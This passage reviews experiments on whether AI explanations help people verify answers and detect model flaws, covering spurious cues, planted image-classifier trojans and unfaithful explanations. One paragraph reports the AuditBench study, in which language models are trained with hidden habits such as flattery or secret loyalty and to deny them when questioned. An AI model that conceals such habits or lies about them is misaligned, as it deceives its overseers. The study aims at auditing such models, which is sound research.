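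The table is therefore more an illustration of the argument than a test of it. The evidence for verifiability comes more from experiments that varied how much effort checking took, such as the one that compared highlighted and written paths. The factory workers' success with heatmaps of circuit boards is also consistent with the argument.

### Tests with language models

Recent experiments have mostly studied how people check the output of language models. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared showing a model's reasoning as plain text with showing it in three interactive displays. People verified the reasoning more accurately and quickly with the interactive displays.

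However, explanations that are easy to read are not always good for checking answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers using a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an explanation by a language model. The explanation was associated with poorer error detection. For answers that combined information into a list or summary, people were somewhat more accurate with the full document than with either shorter aid, and those who saw the explanation relied more on the AI's answer.

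Fok and Weld could reply that the language model's explanation was easy to read but did not let people verify the answer. That is plausible, but they could say the same about almost any explanation that failed to help. To test their argument, researchers would have to measure verifiability before they know whether the explanation helped, for instance by timing people as they check an answer with the explanation and as they solve the task without it.

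People seem to want evidence they can check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used the fact-checking task described earlier, in which people either accept an AI's verdict or ask for more research. The 208 participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They named these documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

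Making evidence easy to open may matter a great deal. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on any of the links in language-model answers only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In early trials of their own task, with the documents on the same page and no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

Yet people can check an answer and still be misled. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while they searched for information with a chatbot, but many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had told them. When the chatbot's information was wrong, people also agreed with it more often if it had a warm manner.

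The cost-benefit rule also implies that people will check less as models improve. With 10 cents at stake, a check is worth 2 cents if the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 cents if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) adds that people learn to judge for themselves by checking answers. An assistant that is always right could therefore teach them less than one they know makes mistakes, even if every answer comes with a correct explanation. The paper explores this possibility with a simulation and proposes a way to test it.

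## Knowledge the model lacks and cases unlike its training data

A person has to know something about a task to check an answer. Fok and Weld point out that even someone following a path through a maze needs to know what makes a path valid. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation can reveal a model's mistake only to someone who already has intuitions about the task. These intuitions can be anything from a doctor's knowledge of where the prostate appears on a scan to a layperson's belief that older people reoffend less. Intuitions can be wrong, so having them does not guarantee a better decision.

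### Why an explanation needs an informed reader

Like the earlier proof about ideal decision-makers, the argument starts from the fact that an explanation computed from the model and the case adds no information about the right answer. The explanation can still help a person predict the model's answer if that answer is hidden. Once the answer is shown, a person who knows nothing about the task can't do better than to accept it every time, with or without an explanation. The proof assumes the model has already given its best answer, so the explanation can't contain a better one.

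Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of characters with sport, but still can't tell whether the link makes sense.

The proof does not cover displays that include information about the model's past mistakes. Even someone who knew nothing about the task could learn which answers are more likely to be wrong from a confidence score that researchers had checked against real outcomes. The paper recommends adding such information, for example how accurate the model is when a certain word strongly affects its prediction.

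People who do have intuitions can use an explanation to check whether the model used relevant information and whether that information should push the answer in the direction it did. An explanation might also teach them something new. In the fake hotel reviews described earlier, the word "Chicago" is, surprisingly, a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to name the city and rarely mention a particular street.

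To test how intuitions affect people's responses, the researchers had 242 online participants judge whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only the person's age and education, with an invented AI prediction and a highlight on whichever attribute had supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the attributes were labelled "feature A" and "feature B" so that they had no intuitions to apply. These participants agreed with 71 per cent of the predictions, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the attributes' real names. However, half the predictions went against common expectations, so anyone who judged by those expectations would have agreed about half the time.

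The next table covers the 70 participants who saw the real names and believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

| Prediction | Highlighted attribute | Agreed with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their expectations | Education, which supports it | 90.7% |
| Fits their expectations | Age, which points the other way | 83.6% |
| Contradicts their expectations | Age, which supports it | 25.0% |
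| Contradicts their expectations | Education, which points the other way | 22.1% |

An explanation that made no sense lowered agreement with a plausible prediction by seven percentage points (p = 0.017). A sensible explanation for an implausible prediction raised agreement by only about three points. People seem to have judged mainly by whether the prediction itself was plausible. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show whether their intuitions would help them catch real errors.

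### How people decide to overrule a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to people make such judgements. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either 16 incomes or the professions in 16 online biographies. They first worked alone, then judged the same cases again while thinking aloud, this time with a model's predictions, of which ten of the 16 were right. For half the cases they also saw feature attributions from LIME, and for the other half they saw the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

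Participants overruled the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the person who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and decided to "ignore the AI prediction". Others found fault with the explanation, for instance because it gave age too little weight. Still others noticed signs that the model was unreliable on that kind of case.

| | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
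| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The similar cases were most useful when they showed the model's earlier mistakes. The model had mislabelled both similar cases in 23 of the 78 trials where its current prediction was wrong, but in none of the 130 where it was right. People reached the right answer in 20 of those 23 trials, but in only 9 of the 33 where the model had labelled both similar cases correctly and was wrong about the current one.

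This result fits the formal argument, because the true answers shown beside the similar cases can't be obtained from the model's own workings. It also means that much of the benefit came from a warning that software could give without an explanation, and that a reader could use with little knowledge of the task. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with similar cases, although people chosen for a poor first score tend to do better the second time anyway.

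When shown feature attributions, some participants abandoned correct answers they had reached on their own. One said the highlighted words made them "think less". Others said they had no strong view and deferred to the model. Yet 11 participants preferred the attributions, while 10 preferred the similar cases. Of the 11 who preferred the attributions, 7 had been more accurate with the similar cases.

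The accuracy figures are tentative. People were more accurate with similar cases than when working alone, but the gain was significant only for biographies (p = 0.04), not for incomes (p = 0.07), and it includes any benefit from a second attempt. No participant saw the model's predictions without an explanation.

### Extra information

Complementary knowledge is relevant information or skill that the person has and the model lacks. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested extra information and different skills in separate experiments. Neither experiment included explanations, so any gain came from what the person and the model each knew or could do.

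In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the asking prices of 15 houses, saw a model's estimates and then gave final estimates. The model used each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone saw these facts, and 48 people also saw a photograph of each house.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
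| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people with photographs did significantly better than the model alone. Working by themselves, they were still much less accurate than the model, but they were closer to the true price on more of the houses where it went wrong. Always using the better of the person's and the model's estimates would have cut the model's average error by $61,970 with photographs and by $42,995 without. People achieved 45 per cent of that improvement with photographs and 34 per cent without. In both groups, other changes they made to the estimates added a net total of about $12,000 to the average error.

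A software fault provided similar evidence from a real workplace. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using government records. For a time, some of the tool's inputs were wrong, which distorted some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

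When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The tool flagged the reports it scored as highest-risk, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Among reports below the top scores, screeners were not clearly less likely to investigate when the displayed score was too high.

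The screeners took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they had also heard the calls, could look up the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. They could have departed from a wrong score in the right direction without noticing that it was wrong, because anyone who gave some weight to the other evidence as well as the score would have tended to do so.

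The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed its inputs, screeners might have discovered the fault. But they might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the original records, which would have made errors harder to catch. The county's data can't show which would have happened.

### Different skill

Hemmer and colleagues tested skill by giving people and models the same information. In their second experiment, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories with help from one of two image classifiers. The researchers had trained one classifier in the usual way and the other to do well on pictures that people find difficult. Each classifier mislabelled four of the 15 photographs.

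People working alone mislabelled about 30 per cent of the photographs. With the ordinary classifier they mislabelled 24.7 per cent, and with the one trained to complement them 14.6 per cent. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the two classifiers were equally accurate on them, so the difference came from which photographs each classifier got wrong. On the full test set, the complementary classifier had an error rate of 33.8 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for the ordinary one, so the benefit in normal use could be smaller.

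Differences in knowledge also affect how good a model can become before a person has nothing to add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that the more a person's information overlaps with the model's, the narrower the range of model ability in which the two together can do better than either alone. Below that range, people lose more by misusing the model's advice than they gain from it, and above it, the model does better without them. Useful differences may also be hard to create deliberately. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on a range of forecasting questions, current models do not naturally make errors in a pattern that complements people. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had limited success.

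An explanation could help by highlighting information that the model has and the person lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested this with house prices. AI advice without an explanation reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points, and adding a standard feature attribution made no difference (5.9 points). A version that also highlighted this complementary information reduced the error by 6.9 points, a small gain.

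### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

A model can also lack knowledge because a case is unlike anything in its training data. Most experiments avoid such out-of-distribution cases by taking the training and test cases at random from one dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that this flatters the model and leaves people with little to contribute. They therefore tested people on both familiar and shifted cases from three datasets:

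- ICPSR, records of American defendants released before trial. The task was to predict whether they would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. The model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, and the shifted cases were younger.
- COMPAS, records used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The model learned from people aged 26 or over, and the shifted cases were again younger.
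- BIOS, online biographies to sort into five professions. The model learned from biographies of at least 281 characters, and the shifted cases were shorter.

For each dataset, 1,296 crowd workers completed a short training phase and then judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases each. The researchers divided them equally into six groups. One group had no AI in either phase. The other five had static or interactive explanations during training, then no help, static explanations or interactive ones during the test. A static explanation showed the prediction and coloured the features that had influenced it. An interactive explanation also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

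The shift made a large difference even without any AI help. The table compares the model with the group that worked alone.

| Dataset and cases | People alone | Model alone | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR, shifted | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS, familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS, shifted | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS, familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
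| BIOS, shifted | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

On ICPSR, the model's accuracy fell by more than 13 points on the shifted cases and people's fell by five, which left people slightly more accurate than the model. Both were then close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The biographies were the only task on which people did better on the shifted cases than on the unshifted ones.

With AI help, people were less accurate than the model on the familiar cases in all three datasets. They generally came closer to it on the shifted cases but did not significantly outperform it in any condition. The gap also narrowed for people who worked alone, so explanations can't be the main reason. The model was less accurate on the shifted cases, which made it easier to match.

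Liu and colleagues also found that people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions about the shifted ICPSR cases, and suggest that people may be better at spotting its mistakes there. But agreement also fell among people who never saw the predictions and so could match them only by coincidence. A similar drop among people who saw the predictions is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the model's errors.

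The experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations on either kind of case, because every group that saw predictions also saw explanations. On the biographies, people who had AI help during the test were more accurate than those without it, but the predictions alone could have caused this. On the two sets of defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly among the six conditions.

Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate, or less likely to accept wrong predictions, than static ones did. They seemed more useful to people judging defendants, but not to people judging biographies. Sessions with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the other conditions. In a pilot study with 15 people, some hardly touched the controls, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

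Exploring the model may have strengthened people's existing beliefs. On the ICPSR dataset, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three best predictors. On COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex, although race was among the best predictors in that dataset.

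The pilot also showed how an intuition can lead someone to reject a useful pattern. A violent offence raised the model's predicted chance that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, but one participant thought it should lower that chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people charged with serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose.

### Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge

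When a person's reasoning differs from a model's, the person may be wrong. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested whether explanations can help professionals recognise this. In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments. In the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing the AI's answer first. A randomly chosen group began by studying graphs of how each input affected the AI's predictions in general, along with three examples. The others saw no explanation.

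People who had seen the explanation judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often and chose better which cases to delegate. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might discover that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and start to doubt their own judgement of new clients. The explanation did not change how people made predictions or their understanding of the AI.

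This benefit came from the explanation, since the comparison group had the same AI. But people who delegate a case don't get to check the AI's answer, so the explanation didn't help them detect its errors. The benefit also depends on people being right to doubt their own judgment. If the loan officer had been right about new clients, the explanation would have encouraged them to hand over cases they could judge well. In Allegheny County, a similar loss of confidence could have led the screeners to follow the faulty scores.

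## Finding a flaw in a model rather than in one answer

A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them can be right about nearly every photograph in its test set, so checking its answers one by one may turn up few errors. Someone who discovers that it relies on snow can predict that it will fail on a wolf in a meadow, and can retrain it or refuse to use it. Explanations look more promising for finding such flaws than for judging single answers, because they can reveal a bad reason behind a right answer, and the same bad reason recurs across cases.

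### Wolves, atheists and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built such a classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again.

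Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

No group looked at the photographs twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change could come from answering the question a second time, though probably not most of it. More seriously, nobody judged a sound classifier, so trust may have fallen only because LIME's patchy pictures make people distrust any classifier. Colin and colleagues' version of the task, described earlier, did have a comparison group without heatmaps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, adds that people who trained with uninformative heatmaps predicted the classifier's behavior worse than people who trained with none. So the content of the heatmaps mattered, at least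 for predicting what the classifier would do.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a well-known collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism. A classifier can do well on these posts by learning authors' names and message headers, which don't help it classify other text. The researchers compared a classifier trained on the original posts with one trained after they had removed many of these features.

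| | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on other web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers compared two classifiers, of which the one with the higher test accuracy would do worse in the real world. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for a handful of posts, with up to six words highlighted in each, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the display was shown to 100 people. They were good at picking the better classifier with LIME and with a cruder method that deletes words until the prediction changes.

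They did better still when software chose which posts to show. It gives each word j an importance

I(j) = √(Σ |W(i, j)|)

where W(i, j) is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i, and the sum runs over all the posts. It then adds posts one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation contributes the most importance from words not yet shown. A person who can look at only six posts therefore sees a wide range of the words the classifier relies on.

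The experiment shows that people with explanations were a better guide than test accuracy, but it doesn't show that they did better than people without explanations would have, because no group saw the posts and predictions without highlighted words. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same collection and missed its serious problems. Highlighting the words also made the task fairly easy, since people only had to notice which classifier used more words unrelated to religion.

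In the third experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should stop using. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting ones, which produced 250 classifiers. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work over the three rounds, which removed about 200 words. Accuracy rose on the religious web pages, which the workers didn't know about.

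This is the most convincing of the three results, because it does not depend on what people said about the model. But the experiment did not compare these workers with people who deleted words from a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words, so most of the choices were obvious. The explanations may have helped mainly by narrowing thousands of words to a short list.

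### Sound and faulty dog classifiers

Unlike the husky test, the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included a properly working classifier. It asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that recognises ten breeds of dog. They saw photographs with each version's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether that version was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

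One version was sound, and three had faults that produced visibly wrong labels. For instance, the researchers had scrambled the labels in one version's training data. People rejected these three and mostly said they had relied on the model's labels rather than the heatmaps. The last version had learned from pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. The test pictures had those backgrounds too, so its labels would have given people little reason for suspicion.

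| Average rating | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmaps | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the three heatmap methods, people rated the background classifier more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one. Most people also said that the heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected. The paper's conclusion that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps is therefore too harsh for those two methods. With the third, Integrated Gradients, people rated the background classifier slightly higher than the sound one. Everyone saw heatmaps of some kind, so it isn't clear how much of the suspicion came from the heatmaps and how much from the odd images themselves, such as a beagle in a canyon.

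### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Snow behind a wolf is easy to suspect, and nearly half of the students named it before they saw an explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a harder case in which an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag on the film. If she suspects the tag, she can check whether the heatmap highlights it on X-rays that carry it. Otherwise, she may look only at X-rays without a tag, and nothing in those heatmaps points to the flaw.

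Other explanations have the same limitation. To get a concept score, which measures how strongly the model's prediction of a class depends on an idea such as "stripes", the user must first name the idea and collect pictures of it. A list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction will be full of tagged X-rays only if the user asks about a tagged X-ray. An experiment in which people already know the flaw therefore tests only whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion. Anyone inspecting an unfamiliar model has more need to know whether an explanation can prompt a suspicion in the first place.

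Adebayo and colleagues first compared the explanations by computer. They trained models to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlights only the planted cue (1 is a perfect match). On X-rays of hands, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps of a model without this flaw also tended to highlight the tag when it was in the picture, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who uses a heatmap to check a suspected flaw may therefore wrongly conclude that the model has it.

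They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues, but not the others. Some people saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

| What people saw | Not warned: sound | Not warned: faulty | Warned: sound | Warned: faulty |
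|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works against an unsuspected flaw. The ratings in the table are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty classifier a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But they gave the faulty classifier a 3, which means undecided, and a company might well release a product that its testers are undecided about. People who saw the influential training pictures gave both classifiers lower ratings, which is the general suspicion that the husky test could not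 rule out.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. But it scores the explanations by computer, and a person may not notice a difference that software can measure.

The engineer could also test a suspected cue, such as the hospital tag, more simply and without a heatmap, by adding it to pictures that lack it and counting how often the prediction switches to the class linked with it. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to check that their faulty models were faulty. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

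### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested professionals rather than students or crowd workers. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, along with one of two popular tools for explaining it. One tool was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the whole model can be plotted. The other was SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a given prediction.

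The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, so the charts showed a jump in income at that age. Only four people found anything odd about the jump. One participant who noticed it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

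On average, people noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or doubt as noticing. That average overstates how much the tools helped. Ten people saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it, but neither point takes much help from a chart to see. People noticed the other four problems only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

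Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice a suspicion about it. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deployment. Fewer than 6 per cent could say accurately what the scores on any of the charts meant.

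Neither study had a group without a tool, so the tools may still have helped. But the studies show that people who build models professionally can see evidence of a flaw and explain it away.

### Flaws planted in an image classifier

A trojan is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in one image classifier by relabelling a small share of its training pictures. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Four were textures spread over the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier label a photograph containing it "cicada".

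Heatmaps are little help in finding such a rule unless the user already has a picture containing the trigger. Even with such pictures, most of the 16 heatmap methods the researchers scored by computer had trouble beating a program that only marks edges. The researchers therefore tested people with feature synthesis, which starts from the wrong answer and generates pictures that push the model towards it. For example, if the pictures generated for "cicada" repeatedly show prongs, the trigger may be a fork.

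A thousand people took part, 100 for each of nine methods and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, they looked at ten generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. This is a fair substitute for the score of a group without a tool, since nothing else in the survey pointed to the answer. People scored well above that with the best methods, but no method led them to the right trigger more than half the time. The group that saw all nine outputs scored highest, but the difference was not significant. No method helped people identify the triggers that were textures.

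The test was easier than a real search in some ways, since people knew there was a flaw and the right answer was on the list. Casper and colleagues add that models learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. But someone debugging a real model could test a guess on new pictures, which the survey did not allow.

### Recent tests

Two recent human-subject studies looked at tables and text. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a model of who will pass the American bar exam. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everybody will pass would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

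The 83 participants judged eight candidates. The comparison group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and three similar candidates with their real results. All of this information was correct. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent for the others, and accepted 89.3 per cent of its wrong predictions, against 75.3 per cent. The group with the least information was the most likely to report a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of its 28 members did, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

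The experiment shows that a page full of accurate detail can make a flaw harder to see than a nearly empty page does. It doesn't show that an accurate feature attribution would have failed, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the model, such as a score for how much each input mattered.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied a cue that nobody had planted, the word "Chicago", which predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. In a small study, people who saw only highlighted words often made up reasons for them that had nothing to do with the model. When shown the words together with a language model's guess at the broader pattern, eight participants began to reason about how fake reviews are written instead of about single words. They accepted the guesses mostly when these fitted their own rules of thumb.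 The study compared the guesses with highlighted words alone, and it examined how people reasoned rather than how many flaws they found.

Some researchers now test tools for finding hidden flaws in language models by measuring how much they help an AI agent rather than a person. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An agent that could only chat with a model was allowed ten guesses and named the habit 35.5 per cent of the time. This rose to as much as 58.0 per cent when the agent had a tool that used a second AI to write many varied prompts for the model. Tools that look inside the model helped with some of the easier targets but did little or nothing for the rest. In some cases a tool found the right evidence, but the agent ignored it, lost it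 among irrelevant results or drew no conclusion from it, much as Kaur's data scientists did with the jump at age 38.

These figures are not direct evidence about people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that they also may not apply to flaws that arise on their own, because the results can depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

### Better than on single decisions?

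Explanations probably help people more with flawed models than with single wrong answers, but only if the flaw is visible, appears in the cases shown, and involves a feature people recognise as irrelevant. People can conclude little from highlighted words in a review alone. When the highlighted feature is snow, however, they only have to know that snow is not part of a wolf, and they need to see this a few times at most. That makes the explanation easy to check, which also distinguished the circuit boards and mazes in earlier sections.

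When these conditions fail, the results look no better than for single decisions. The 2022 dog experiment is the only one described here that included a sound model, a faulty model and a group that saw only predictions. In that experiment, participants who had not been warned shifted by only one point on a five-point scale. No experiment described here gave people the same explanations both for finding a flaw in a model and for making single decisions, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

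People can also find a model's flaws without explanations, but most of these experiments did not offer participants other methods. Testing the atheism classifier on web pages from outside the original collection would have exposed its flaw, and testing the wolf classifier on photographs of wolves on grass would have shown that it relied on snow. In the bar-exam study, a table of the model's predictions by race and sex would have revealed its entire rule.

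## When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can reveal a model's flaw only if it describes the model accurately. Many explanations don't, and these are called unfaithful. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them but its explanation highlights their ears, the explanation is unfaithful, even if ears are a good way to identify wolves. An explanation can also be false, meaning it gets facts about the world wrong. One bird-identification program supported the label "cerulean warbler" by mentioning a grey head, which cerulean warblers don't have.

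The two faults can occur separately. If the program did learn to associate grey heads with cerulean warblers, its explanation was faithful but false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes such an explanation as right about the model and wrong about the task. Fok and Weld illustrate the opposite case with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. The justification may be sound even though it played no part in finding the answer.

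Experiments on incorrect explanations have mostly tested something simpler than either fault, namely whether the explanation fits the answer it comes with.

### Photographs that do not match the label

The warbler example comes from Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Some people saw a written description of the bird. The others saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird by the AI's own measure, without species names. The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong. Each participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect explanation.

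| | Explanation fits the AI's answer | Explanation does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | A magnolia warbler, with three photographs of magnolia warblers | A Nashville warbler, with photographs of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart |
| **AI is wrong** | A mislabelled bird, with three photographs of the species the AI named | A Tennessee warbler labelled "orange-crowned warbler", with three photographs of Tennessee warblers |

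In the last example, the "incorrect" photographs show the right species. Photographs that don't match the AI's answer can be a useful warning, and experienced birdwatchers seem to have treated them as one. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, these experts kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if they did. Experts also switched to the AI's right answers more often when the photographs matched, by 16 percentage points, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Matching photographs apparently made experts more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

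The 53 non-experts had identified only about 7 per cent of the birds on their own, so they depended heavily on the AI, which identified about half of them correctly. They were right 49 per cent of the time when the photographs fitted the AI's answers and 37 per cent of the time when the photographs didn't fit, mainly because they then followed fewer of the AI's right answers. A poor fit could warn them that an answer was wrong, but this was of little use because they seldom knew the right one.

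Written descriptions made much less difference, perhaps because features such as brown wings fit many species. Adding "definitely" or "might be" to the explanations had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the AI. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with none.

### What people learn from a false explanation

A person may remember a false explanation after making the decision. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six alone, then twelve with or without an AI's help, then six more alone. The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers and explanations, and the researchers used only buildings it had classified correctly. For the incorrect explanations, they had it cite features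 of the other two styles, and they avoided claims that people could refute by looking at the picture. Finally, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy on the twelve | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
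| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

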